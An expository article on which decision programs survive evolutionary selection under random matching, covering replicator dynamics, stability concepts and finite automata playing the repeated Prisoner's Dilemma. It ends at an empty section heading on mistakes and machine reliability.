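# Which decision programs survive evolutionary selection when opponents are drawn at random

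## Programs, random matching and what it means to survive

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members follow fixed rules of behaviour, where a rule becomes more or less common according to the payoffs it earns against the other rules present. Its first arguments came from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, R. A. Fisher used this reasoning in 1930 to explain why males and females are about equally numerous even in species where most males never mate, and a 1973 paper on animal conflict by John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the field's central concept of stability.

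The theory does not depend on genes. The rule can be a habit that people copy from one another, or it can be a computer program. Programs make a clean case because a program's text determines what it does in every situation it can meet. The question is which programs remain after a long period of selection if each plays against opponents drawn at random from the whole population. The answer depends on the game, on what information a program can get about its opponent, and on what "remain" means, since game theorists have several definitions that do not always agree.

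### A population that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma

Take a very large population in which every member runs one of n programs, and write x_i for the share that runs program i. Chance pairs the members, and each pair plays a game for two. A matrix A holds the payoffs: the entry A_ij is what program i earns against program j. Every program, whatever its own type, meets program j with probability x_j, so the expected payoff of program i is the sum of A_ij x_j over all j, or (Ax)_i for short. The average payoff in the population is xAx. The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker proposed in 1978, sets the growth rate of each program equal to the difference between the two:

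growth rate of program i = (Ax)_i − xAx

A program that earns more than the average gains share, and one that earns less loses it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma recurs throughout this literature. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The story of two prisoners and a prosecutor came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. Each player either cooperates or defects. The payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. The values T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1 keep the arithmetic simple.

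| A player's own move | Payoff against a cooperator | Payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the opponent's by 3, whatever the opponent does. Defecting therefore always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, but two players who both defect get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would get by both cooperating.

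Now let the population contain only two programs, CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. If x is the share of CooperateBot, then

- CooperateBot earns 2x − (1 − x) = 3x − 1,
- DefectBot earns 3x,
- the population average is x(3x − 1) + (1 − x)(3x) = 2x.

The growth rate of CooperateBot is (3x − 1) − 2x = x − 1, so its share changes at the rate −x(1 − x). This is negative for every x strictly between 0 and 1, so DefectBot displaces CooperateBot from every mixed start. The ratio of CooperateBots to DefectBots shrinks as e^(−t), so a population that begins with 99 per cent CooperateBots has 40 per cent at time 5 and less than half of one per cent at time 10. The average payoff falls from 1.98 towards 0. Other payoff values with T > R and P > S change the speed but not the direction, because DefectBot still earns more than CooperateBot at every x.

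William Sandholm, in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, derives the equation from imitation, so it can apply even if programs don't reproduce. From time to time, a member of the population looks at another member chosen at random and, if the other earns more, copies its program with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. In the example, only CooperateBots switch. A CooperateBot looks at a DefectBot with probability 1 − x and the payoff difference is 1, so the share of CooperateBots falls at the rate x(1 − x), as before.

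The equation never introduces a program that is absent, so a population made up entirely of CooperateBots stays as it is until a mutation, which the equation does not include, adds a DefectBot. A population can therefore be at rest without being able to survive a newcomer. The equation is also an approximation for large populations over a limited time. Sandholm shows that, as the population grows, the probability that the random process stays within any chosen distance of the equation's solution up to any fixed date approaches one. No such guarantee covers an unlimited time, over which rare accidents can accumulate and carry the population far from that solution.

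### Tests of survival

The payoff of program s against program m is u(s, m). The oldest test is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A single program s passes when u(s, s) is at least as large as u(m, s) for every alternative m. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, DefectBot passes because it earns 0 against itself, while CooperateBot earns −1 against it. CooperateBot fails because it earns 2 against itself, while DefectBot earns 3 against it.

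The Nash test compares payoffs against the resident program and leaves out what happens when two mutants meet. Suppose two programs each earn 1 if both send a signal and 0 otherwise. Staying silent is then a Nash equilibrium because a lone sender in a silent population earns 0, the same as everyone else. But if a share y of the population sends, senders earn y on average and silent programs earn 0, so the replicator equation makes y grow at the rate y²(1 − y). Any positive share of senders eventually takes over, even though silence is a Nash equilibrium.

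Maynard Smith and Price closed this gap with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, a strategy that, once common, earns strictly more than any rare mutant. Because nearly every opponent of a rare mutant is a resident, payoffs against the resident decide the matter first, and payoffs against the mutant only break ties. So s is an ESS if, for every mutant m,

- u(s, s) > u(m, s), or
- u(s, s) = u(m, s) and u(s, m) > u(m, m).

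DefectBot meets the first condition in the one-round game. The silent program ties on the first comparison and loses the second 0 to 1.

A mixture of strategies can also survive. In the Hawk-Dove game, two animals contest a resource of value V, and an animal injured in a fight loses C. Two Hawks earn (V − C)/2 each on average, a Hawk that meets a Dove earns V while the Dove earns 0, and two Doves earn V/2 each. With V = 2 and C = 4, neither pure strategy is evolutionarily stable, because a rare Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a rare Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1. The two types earn the same when each makes up half the population, and under the replicator equation, any population that starts with both types converges to that mixture. The individual strategy of playing Hawk with probability one half is evolutionarily stable.

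The strict inequality in the definition of an ESS is hard for programs to satisfy. Adding a line that never runs to any program produces a different program with identical behaviour. Unless the game penalises length or lets programs inspect one another's text, the two earn the same, so the original fails the strict inequality. A weaker concept, the neutrally stable strategy (NSS), allows such ties. Once common, an NSS earns at least as much as any rare mutant; in the tie-breaking condition, "greater than" becomes "at least as great as". A mutant that ties has no advantage but may persist, and its share may drift up or down by chance.

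Drift is sometimes harmless, but the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how it can do harm. Two programs play the game repeatedly, with a 0.9 chance of another round after each one, so they play ten rounds on average. Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The expected totals are as follows.

| Program | Against Tit-for-Tat | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
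|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-Tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| CooperateBot | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 30 | 0 |

DefectBot cannot enter a population of Tit-for-Tat, where it earns 3 and the residents earn 20, but CooperateBot can, because it also earns 20. Tit-for-Tat is neutrally stable here because a mutant can match its 20 only by cooperating with it in every round, and such a mutant also cooperates with its own copies, earning only 20 from them. But if the share of CooperateBot rises by chance to y, a new DefectBot earns 30y + 3(1 − y) = 3 + 27y on average. DefectBot spreads once this exceeds 20, which happens when y passes 17/27, or about 63 per cent.

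This is an indirect invasion, in which a harmless mutant drifts in and allows a second mutant to spread that could not have entered alone. The economist Matthijs van Veelen proved that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, when the chance of another round is high enough, every strategy, including DefectBot, can be invaded this way. A version of Tit-for-Tat that defects in the first round earns 0 against both DefectBot and itself, so it can drift in freely. Ordinary Tit-for-Tat and this suspicious version take turns exploiting each other, which earns ordinary Tit-for-Tat about 9, so it can begin to spread once the suspicious version makes up a little over a tenth of the population.

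A neutrally stable strategy that also closes off such routes is called "robust against indirect invasions". *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) proves that a strategy has this property exactly when it belongs to a certain minimal set, made up of the strategy and its direct and indirect neutral mutants. It also proves that, under the replicator equation, the population returns to such a set after a small disturbance. The population may move among the members of the set but does not leave it.

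Every ESS is therefore robust against indirect invasions, every robust strategy is neutrally stable, and every neutrally stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but none of the converses holds. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, if the game is long enough and the set of strategies is unrestricted, no strategy is an ESS or robust against indirect invasions, but infinitely many are neutrally stable and infinitely many are Nash equilibria. Whether a program "survives" in that game can therefore depend on the definition used. In simulations that run for many generations, cooperation tends to rise, collapse and rise again.

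Stochastic stability is not part of this nesting, because it concerns where a population spends its time rather than whether one mutant can enter. Foster and Young's 1990 paper *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, which shares its title with Sandholm's notes, pointed out that an ESS need not be stable in the long run if random shocks keep arriving. A population spends almost all its time in stochastically stable states when small random mutations never stop. Formally, a state is stochastically stable if its probability stays positive in the limit as the mutation rate goes to zero.

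A game with two stable outcomes shows what the concept adds. Two A-players earn 4 each and two B-players earn 2 each. When an A-player meets a B-player, A earns 0 and B earns 3. Both A and B are evolutionarily stable. A is efficient, but B is safer, since it earns 2.5 on average against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, while A earns 2. Suppose the population has 30 players and each earns its average payoff against all the others, as in a 1993 model by Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Selection favours A once at least 21 players use it, so mutation must produce 21 A-players to escape from B but only 10 B-players to escape from A. When mutations are rare, the escape from A is far more likely, and the population spends almost all its time at B even though players earn less there.

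That calculation gives every player the average payoff, as the replicator equation does. In 1996, Robson and Vega-Redondo instead had each player meet a single random opponent before selection acts. Two A-mutants who happen to meet then earn 4 each while all the B-players earn 2, so two mutations and some luck are enough to move the population to A. Returning to B takes mutations in about a fifth of the population, so A becomes the stochastically stable outcome. Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, showed that a large enough population again spends nearly all its time at B if players revise their strategies one at a time and the mutation rate stays fixed at some low level. This is because the effects of random matching average out in large populations. A claim about stochastic stability should therefore specify the population size, the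 mutation rate and the number of meetings between revisions.

### What random matching assumes

All the calculations so far assume random matching, so a program's type carries no information about its opponent's type. CooperateBot and DefectBot both face a cooperator with probability x. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1994) worked out what changes when individuals tend to meet others of their own type, as happens among relatives or in populations whose members stay near their place of birth.

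The Prisoner's Dilemma above shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a fraction r of each program's meetings is with its own type and the remaining 1 − r are random. CooperateBot then earns 2r + (1 − r)(3x − 1), and DefectBot earns 0·r + (1 − r)(3x). The difference between them is

2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1.

The difference does not depend on the share x, so from every mixed start cooperation wins if r exceeds 1/3 and loses if r is below 1/3. This threshold is the cost of cooperating, 1, divided by the benefit it gives, 3. Random matching is the case r = 0, where the difference is the −1 found earlier.

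Cooperation spreads in this calculation even though defection is still the better reply to either action. Skyrms states more generally that, with correlated pairing, selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy against every opponent. Skyrms also states that when correlation is perfect (r = 1), each type plays only against itself, so selection must favour a strictly efficient strategy if one exists.

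Geography can have similar effects without any fixed r. Nowak and May placed players on a square lattice and let them play only their neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that defectors took over at T = 2.8, R = 1.1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, as the replicator equation predicts. With T lowered to 1.2, cooperators and defectors coexisted in a repeating cycle. At T = 1.61, R = 1.01, P = 0.01 and S = 0, regions of cooperators and defectors kept invading each other indefinitely. Random matching is a severe test of a cooperative program because it removes the effects of both geography and kinship, so the program must survive without meeting other cooperators more often than chance.

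Skyrms connects the pairing of opponents to a dispute in the philosophy of decision. If someone plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a person who reasons much as they do, their own cooperation is good evidence that the other will cooperate too, though it does not cause the other to do so. On one view, which follows Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, an agent should weigh outcomes by their probability given the act, so such evidence counts. Causal decision theorists reply that only the effects of the act should count, and they recommend defection. In a population with correlated pairing, a type's average payoff has the same form as Jeffrey's formula, with the probability of each opponent conditional on the type itself. Skyrms therefore argues that Jeffrey's theory supplies the right framework for correlated evolution. When matching is random, conditioning on the type makes no difference,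 and the formula reduces to (Ax)_i. The parallel settles which types multiply, but not what a single agent ought to do when its act does not alter the kind of opponent it faces.

### Programs that do more than a fixed action

Under random matching, a program can't choose its opponents, but it can still respond to how they play. Tit-for-Tat meets DefectBot as often as any other program does, yet loses only 1 point to it over ten rounds, because it stops cooperating after the first. It cooperates mostly with programs that cooperate in return. Skyrms counts reciprocity, signalling, detection of an opponent's type and kinship among the sources of correlation. A program can supply the first three itself, even at r = 0, provided it does more than play one fixed action.

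A program can remember past rounds and respond to them, as a finite automaton does with its internal states. It can also read the opponent's source code before it moves. Or it can take a game's payoffs as input and compute an answer, which lets it play games it has never played before.

Each of these abilities puts a program at some disadvantage. Memory makes a program larger, and a larger machine has more parts that can fail and produce errors. Reading and analysing another program takes effort and time, as does working out a game from its payoffs, and in some games a late decision is worth less. Even a very small disadvantage can alter the result. In the ten-round example, CooperateBot and Tit-for-Tat earn the same 20 from each other, so CooperateBot can spread only by drift. If memory lowers Tit-for-Tat's payoff at all, CooperateBot earns strictly more, and selection moves the population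 towards the point at which DefectBot can enter.

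## Repeated games between finite automata that pay for each state

Whether memory lowers a program's payoff depends on how one measures memory. For repeated games, the usual measure is the number of states in a finite automaton, a program with a fixed set of internal states. Each state gives a move, and a transition rule gives the next state based on the opponent's last move. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players who each choose an automaton and prefer one with fewer states when it earns just as much.

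### Four machines and what they earn

CooperateBot and DefectBot need one state each. Tit-for-Tat and Grim need two each. Grim cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| DefectBot | 1 (start) | Defect | 1 | 1 |
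| Tit-for-Tat | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |
| Grim | 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| | 2 | Defect | 2 | 2 |

A machine that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives it needs at least four states.

The machines play forever, and each machine's payoff is its long-run average per round. Two machines with m and n states have only mn pairs of states between them, so eventually a pair recurs and play then repeats in a cycle. The payoff is the average over that cycle, and earlier rounds don't affect it. Tit-for-Tat's one-point loss to DefectBot lowers its average after N rounds by only 1/N, so in the long run both machines average 0.

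Rubinstein supposes that every state in a player's machine carries a very small penalty, however seldom the machine uses it. The preferences are lexicographic: players compare average payoffs first and count states only if the averages are equal. A player prefers a hundred-state machine that averages 2.001 to a one-state machine that averages 2, but prefers the one-state machine if both average 2. Rubinstein treats this as an approximation to a penalty that is tiny relative to the payoffs of the game. The penalty depends only on the number of states and doesn't include the effort of reasoning about an opponent.

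### Why an unused punishment state disappears

When everyone runs Tit-for-Tat, everyone averages 2 and no machine enters its defecting state. Removing that state turns Tit-for-Tat into CooperateBot, which earns the same average here with one fewer state, so the state cost breaks the tie in its favor. Grim has the same weakness because its defecting state also goes unused when it plays a copy of itself. Rubinstein therefore finds that neither machine is even a Nash equilibrium once states have a cost.

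If each state reduces an automaton's payoff by a fixed amount k, Tit-for-Tat nets 2 − 2k and CooperateBot nets 2 − k. Under the replicator equation, CooperateBot's share y then grows at the rate ky(1 − y). With k = 0.01, it takes about 530 units of time to rise from 1 per cent to two thirds. At about that point DefectBot can enter, and it displaces CooperateBot much faster because its advantage is a full point.

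The punishment state is worth having only if the machine uses it often enough. In a population with a share d of DefectBots, Tit-for-Tat averages d more than CooperateBot because it stops cooperating with them, so its second state is worth having when d exceeds k. But successful punishment keeps d near zero. Rubinstein compares an unused punishment state to institutions and human abilities that decay when people do not use them regularly. Mistakes in play would also trigger the punishment state.

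### TAT-FOR-TIT and the modified ESS

A machine can keep its punishment state if it also uses that state against its own copies. Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, built an evolutionary theory in which such machines survive. Their main example, TAT-FOR-TIT, has two states and starts in the defecting one. After each round it repeats its move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected.

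Two copies of TAT-FOR-TIT both defect in the first round. Each then switches to cooperation because the other defected, and keeps cooperating because the other does. Over N rounds each averages 2 − 2/N, which is 1.8 after ten rounds and 1.998 after a thousand. The long-run average is 2, so the opening defection does not reduce it. That defection also lets TAT-FOR-TIT exploit CooperateBot, which never defects and so never triggers the switch to cooperation. CooperateBot averages −1 as a result. Since both states occur in play between copies, removing either one lowers the payoff.

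Defecting against TAT-FOR-TIT brings no advantage either. An opponent that defects while TAT-FOR-TIT is cooperating earns 3, but TAT-FOR-TIT then switches to defection and cooperates again only after a round of mutual defection, in which the opponent earns 0. DefectBot repeats this cycle forever and averages 1.5 per round.

Binmore and Samuelson's test is a modified evolutionarily stable strategy (MESS). A resident machine passes if three things hold for every mutant:

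1. The mutant does not average more against the resident than the resident does against itself.
2. If those averages are equal, the resident averages at least as much against the mutant as the mutant does against itself.
3. If those averages are equal too, the mutant has at least as many states as the resident.

TAT-FOR-TIT passes the test because no opponent averages more than 2 against it, and one that averages exactly 2 must end up in permanent mutual cooperation with it. TAT-FOR-TIT then also averages 2, which is the most that opponent could earn against its own copies. The only smaller machines, CooperateBot and DefectBot, both average less than 2 against it. In a working version of *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson (1991) therefore describe a population consisting only of TAT-FOR-TIT as evolutionarily viable.

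The general result is that a machine can pass only if play between its copies is "utilitarian", meaning it yields the highest total payoff. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players together earn 4 points a round if both cooperate, 2 if only one does, and 0 if both defect. A machine that passes must therefore cooperate with its copies in every round after some opening phase.

To see why, take a resident that averages less than 2 against itself. It must use all its states when it plays a copy of itself, because a version without the unused ones would earn the same and be smaller. It therefore has no state reserved for punishing outsiders. A mutant can exploit this by opening with the move that the resident does not make. If the opponent opens the same way, it must be another mutant, and the two cooperate forever and average 2. If the opponent makes the resident's opening move, the mutant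 then plays as a resident would from whatever state the opening has put its opponent in. It averages what residents average with each other, because the opening does not affect the long-run average. The mutant thus ties against residents and does better against its own kind, which violates the second condition. The mutant may need many more states, but size matters only in the third condition.

Tit-for-Tat displaces DefectBot in this way. Both average 0 against DefectBot, but Tit-for-Tat averages 2 against itself. Binmore and Samuelson also considered populations in which different machines coexist, and again found that only utilitarian outcomes survive.

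Rubinstein had reached the opposite conclusion about cooperation because his solution concept lets a player replace the machine mid-match. After the first round, a player using TAT-FOR-TIT could drop the defecting state, since play between copies never returns to it. Permanent cooperation is therefore impossible under his concept. Programs whose code stays fixed for the whole match cannot drop a state this way.

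### Volij's defence of DefectBot

*In defense of DEFECT* (Volij 2001) applied the standard ESS to the same machines, again using size only to break ties, and found that only DefectBot, which Volij calls DEFECT, survives. In the standard ESS, a machine's payoff already includes its size, so machines are compared first by average payoff against the resident, then by number of states, and then by average payoff against the mutant. Binmore and Samuelson's result differs because they compare the number of states last.

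DefectBot now resists Tit-for-Tat. Both average 0 against DefectBot, and DefectBot is smaller, so size decides the comparison before the 2 that Tit-for-Tat machines earn from each other is considered. DefectBot also resists every other machine, because none averages more than 0 against it and the only other one-state machine, CooperateBot, averages −1.

CooperateBot is not an ESS because DefectBot exploits it. For any machine with two or more states, Volij constructs a mutant that has the same states and moves but ignores its opponent. After each round, the mutant goes to the state that the original would enter when playing a copy of itself. The two machines are the same size and play the same moves when they meet, so every comparison between them is a tie, and the original fails the strict inequality that an ESS requires.

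For TAT-FOR-TIT, this mutant defects once and then cooperates forever, whatever its opponent does, so it still has its defecting state but can no longer punish. Counting states does not remove such a mutant, because it is simpler only in its transitions, which are not counted.

Two machines that behave alike, and so tie, could form a stable group even if neither is stable alone. Volij extended the test to cover sets of machines that tie with one another and together resist every outsider. The only set that passes consists of DefectBot alone. Any such set that contained TAT-FOR-TIT would also have to contain the mutant that ignores its opponent, and DefectBot averages 3 against that mutant.

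Volij also objects to the modified ESS on the ground that a machine can pass it without being a Nash equilibrium. His example is a game with just two machines to choose from:

- Machine A has three states. It cooperates until its opponent has defected twice, then defects for ever.
- Machine B has two states. It defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates for ever.

Two As playing each other average 2. When A meets B, B defects once, A tolerates it, and both average 2 from then on. Two Bs defect forever and average 0. In a population of only As, a player gains by switching to B, which earns the same with one state fewer, so A is not a Nash equilibrium. But if any Bs are present, A has the higher average payoff, which outweighs its extra state under the modified definition.

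A fixed cost makes the reversal less strange. If each state costs k and a share e of the population runs B, then

- A earns 2 − 3k,
- B earns 2(1 − e) − 2k.

B spreads when e is below k/2 and declines when e is above it, so the population settles at e = k/2. That mixture is a Nash equilibrium, and as k shrinks it approaches a population of pure A. Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), in *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, prove more generally that every MESS is a limit of Nash equilibria in nearby games with continuous preferences. They attribute the disagreement with the standard approach to the order in which two limits are taken. The modified ESS suits a cost that is negligible even next to the effect of a few mutants, while the standard ESS suits mutants so rare that even a tiny cost outweighs their effect. Which order fits a population depends on how much a state costs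 and how many mutants are usually present.

The same issue arises in games where players exchange messages before they act. Demichelis and Weibull showed that if lying costs matter only for breaking ties, the efficient outcome is the only stable one in coordination games. Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, argues that this result comes from the discontinuity of the preferences and not from small lying costs as such.

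### Cooper's fixed costs

Cooper's 1996 paper *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity* kept Binmore and Samuelson's setting but subtracted a fixed positive amount from a machine's payoff for each state. Instead of full cooperation, Cooper obtained a folk theorem, a result in which a repeated game supports almost any reasonable payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a neutrally stable machine can earn an average payoff arbitrarily close to any value between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation, provided that the amount subtracted per state is small enough.

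A four-state machine shows how a population can get stuck halfway between constant defection and constant cooperation. The machine defects in states 1, 2 and 3 and cooperates in state 4. After each round in which the opponent's move matches its own, it advances one state, except that it returns from state 4 to state 3. If the moves differ, it goes to state 1. Two copies defect for three rounds and then alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so their average payoff is 1.

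No opponent can average more than 1 against this four-state machine. DefectBot earns 3 once every four rounds and averages 0.75. To do better, a machine must defect exactly three times and then cooperate, and it needs four states to keep count. If k is the payoff deducted for each state, the residents net 1 − 4k and DefectBot nets 0.75 − k, so the four-state machine is neutrally stable whenever k is below 1/12.

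The mutant that defeats inefficient machines under the modified ESS would open with cooperation, recognise its copies and earn 2 from them, but it needs extra states to tell copies from residents. If each state reduces the payoff by a fixed amount, the mutant loses a definite amount in every match with a resident. While it is rare, almost all its matches are with residents, so it cannot enter the population.

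Cooper attributed the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to the positive cost. Volij disagrees, and tests this by holding the solution concept fixed while changing the form of the cost. Under the standard ESS, DefectBot is the only survivor whether the cost is a fixed amount or only breaks ties. Under neutral stability, the folk theorem holds in both cases. Cooper had changed the solution concept along with the cost, because neutral stability applies to ordinary expected payoffs and the modified ESS does not. Volij's comparison shows convincingly that the solution concept explains the difference in results. Costs still matter, because without them Tit-for-Tat ties with DefectBot in long-run averages, does better against its own copies, and invades directly.

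Volij then studied stochastic stability, again with tie-breaking costs, and set an upper limit on the number of states. Each period, every member of a finite population looks at a sample of the machines in use, smaller than half the population, and adopts a best reply to it, choosing at random if several are equally good. Volij proves that everyone ends up running DefectBot, whatever the population's starting point.

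The proof uses a lemma by Abreu and Rubinstein that every machine has a best reply with no more states than itself. The population therefore always has some chance of passing through a series of machines whose number of states never increases. If the series reaches a one-state machine, DefectBot follows immediately. If the number of states stops falling above one, one of the equally good replies ignores its opponent, and everyone may adopt it by chance. DefectBot is the only best reply to that machine, and once everyone runs DefectBot, nobody has a reason to change.

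The population reaches this state even without mutations, so the result holds for every model of how mutations occur, which is unusual for stochastic stability. But the proof only requires that each step have some positive probability. It doesn't estimate how long the process takes, and in a large population that could be a very long time. The proof also assumes that players calculate best replies, whereas under the replicator equation a program's payoff advantage limits how fast it spreads.

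### Indirect invasions with and without costs

A machine that passes Cooper's test may still be invaded indirectly, because neutral stability allows mutants that have lost the ability to punish. The four-state machine ties with a version of itself that plays the same sequence of moves against every opponent. DefectBot averages 1.5 against that version, while the residents earn 1. If enough of these copies accumulate by drift, DefectBot can enter.

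*In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) extends Cooper's analysis to games that continue after each round with probability δ. Opening moves now affect the average payoff, so an opening defection lowers it. The paper proves that with a positive cost per state, every neutrally stable machine must still begin by defecting.

The reason is again that the machine can have no idle states, so its punishment must be a state it also visits when playing a copy. If the state with the worst prospects for the opponent came after the start, the state just before it would be cooperative, because the opponent's prospects worsen only after a round that gave it a high payoff. The opponent would then defect in that round, since defecting could lead to nothing worse than the state that was coming anyway. The worst state must therefore come first, and two copies go through the punishment once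 before they can cooperate.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a neutrally stable machine that opens with exactly n defections earns an average per round, before costs, between

3δⁿ(1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ⁺¹) and 2δⁿ.

With δ = 0.9, a machine with one opening defection earns about 14 to 18 points per match, compared with the 20 that Tit-for-Tat machines would earn against each other. A machine with two opening defections earns about 9 to 16. If δ is below one third, no machine other than DefectBot is even a Nash equilibrium.

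None of these cooperative machines is robust against indirect invasions, because each has a harmless mutant of the same size that does not punish. DefectBot, however, is an ESS for every δ and every positive cost. It also has a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that any single type of mutant must exceed to spread. With δ = 0.9, this share is at least 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent, however small the cost. In the game that lasts for ever, it is only k/2. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) analyses long games without costs, in which DefectBot no longer has this advantage over cooperative machines.

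In theory, then, even the smallest positive cost makes DefectBot by far the most stable machine. Van Veelen and García's simulations, however, show no abrupt change between zero cost and a very small one. As the cost per state fell from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, average cooperation rose and approached its level at zero cost. The simulations used the payoffs of this Prisoner's Dilemma with 1 added to each.

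Chance in a finite population explains this. A larger machine that always defects against DefectBot loses only the penalty for its extra states. If that penalty is tiny, the machine is almost neutral and may spread by luck. Some machines of this kind then allow cooperators to spread. A small penalty also slows the loss of machines that punish defection, because CooperateBot's advantage over Tit-for-Tat is at most the penalty for one state. Larger populations reduce the role of luck, so for a fixed penalty they move the outcome back towards defection.

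With only DefectBot, Tit-for-Tat and CooperateBot available, the population cycles: Tit-for-Tat replaces DefectBot, CooperateBot replaces Tit-for-Tat, and DefectBot replaces CooperateBot. The population spends most of its time at whichever stage is hardest to leave. In the infinitely repeated game, if k/2 is less than one member's share of the population, a single Tit-for-Tat mutant is enough to get past DefectBot's barrier. CooperateBot then replaces Tit-for-Tat only slowly, so the population mostly cooperates. If the population is large enough relative to 1/k, getting past the barrier takes many simultaneous mutants, and the population mostly defects. In the published version of the paper, van Veelen and García (2019) conclude that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and the level reached without costs, depending on the cost and the population size.

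In the simulations of the infinitely repeated game, cooperation was close to zero at a cost of 0.1 per state, as the standard ESS would suggest. At very low costs it levelled off well short of full cooperation, even though every machine that passes the modified ESS cooperates fully in the long run. The modified ESS excludes every machine with an idle state, but such machines persist when states are almost free. Some of them cooperate only part of the time and answer any unexpected move with permanent defection. A mutant that opens with an odd move to recognise its copies triggers this punishment, so the argument for efficiency fails.

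Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, identified a different way for punishment to last. The model uses the replicator equation, deducts a fixed amount from a machine's payoff for each state, and gives the match a small chance of ending after each round. DefectBot is the only single machine that resists every small mutation, and no group containing any other single machine does. Schlag also considered populations already containing a few three-state machines that exploit cooperators unable to punish, but eventually cooperate with TAT-FOR-TIT. These exploiters do worse than TAT-FOR-TIT while most machines punish, but they limit its harmless copies, because a copy that never punishes loses to them in every later round. TAT-FOR-TIT then survives in a stable group with these copies, provided they stay below a certain share of the population.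 As matches get longer and the deduction per state shrinks, this group stays resistant to mutants, while DefectBot loses its resistance because fewer and fewer Grim machines are needed to displace it.

### Can gradual evolution build a punishment scheme?

All these results assume that any machine can appear by mutation. *Adaptive parsimony as an evolutionary solution to the equilibrium selection problem* (André, 2023) argues that biological evolution is far more restricted, because it builds complex abilities in small steps, and selection must favour each step when it occurs. For example, a version of Grim that cooperates only in even-numbered rounds can be a Nash equilibrium, but the ability to tell odd rounds from even ones helps only if the opponents already have it, so no selection pressure could create it.

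André measures the distance between two automata by aligning them as closely as possible and counting the differences that remain. CooperateBot and DefectBot are at distance 1 because they differ only in their single move. Tit-for-Tat is at distance 4 from either. A new strategy can evolve in one step only if, against the residents, it earns more than the current strategy and more than any strategy closer to the current one. An evolutionarily parsimonious equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that a population can reach from a given ancestor through such steps.

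The restriction removes arbitrary patterns of cooperation and punishment, but in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it also removes all reciprocity. If the ancestor is DefectBot, no mutant earns more against DefectBot than DefectBot earns against itself, so selection never favors a first change away from defection. André accepts this conclusion. He considers a chance jump from pure defection to working conditional cooperation too improbable, and argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma is the wrong model for the origin of reciprocity.

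His alternative is a game between an investor and a responder in which investing sometimes benefits both automatically, sometimes benefits the investor only if the responder gives a reward, and sometimes cannot benefit the investor. Only the responder knows which case applies. If the automatic benefit is common enough, an investor gains by investing for one round and continuing only if it benefited, even if responders never give rewards. Selection can therefore produce this conditional behaviour before any reciprocity exists. Once investors behave this way, responders gain by rewarding them whenever a reward leads them to keep investing.

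André's argument is strongest for inherited behaviour, where large useful mutations are rare. It is weaker for programs that people write or copy whole, since Tit-for-Tat can then enter a population in a single step. The argument also covers only what can arise from unconditional defection, so a punishment scheme that is already present may still be stable.

The table shows what survives in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under each concept. A "tie-breaking" cost counts only when average payoffs are equal, and a "fixed" cost is a small positive amount per state.

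| Concept | Cost of a state | What survives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Tie-breaking | DefectBot, TAT-FOR-TIT and others, but not Tit-for-Tat or Grim | Rubinstein; Volij |
| Modified ESS | Tie-breaking | Only machines that cooperate with their copies after an opening phase, such as TAT-FOR-TIT | Binmore and Samuelson |
| Standard ESS | Tie-breaking or fixed | DefectBot | Volij |
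| Stochastic stability, with a limit on size | Tie-breaking | DefectBot | Volij |
| Neutral stability, endless game | Fixed | DefectBot and machines with almost any level of cooperation | Cooper |
| Stability under the replicator equation | Fixed | DefectBot; also TAT-FOR-TIT with its harmless copies if certain exploiters are present | Schlag |
| Robustness against indirect invasions | Fixed | DefectBot | van Veelen and García |
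| Robustness against indirect invasions, long games | None | No machine | van Veelen and García |
| Parsimonious equilibrium, starting from DefectBot | None | DefectBot | André |

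## Mistakes and the reliability of larger machines

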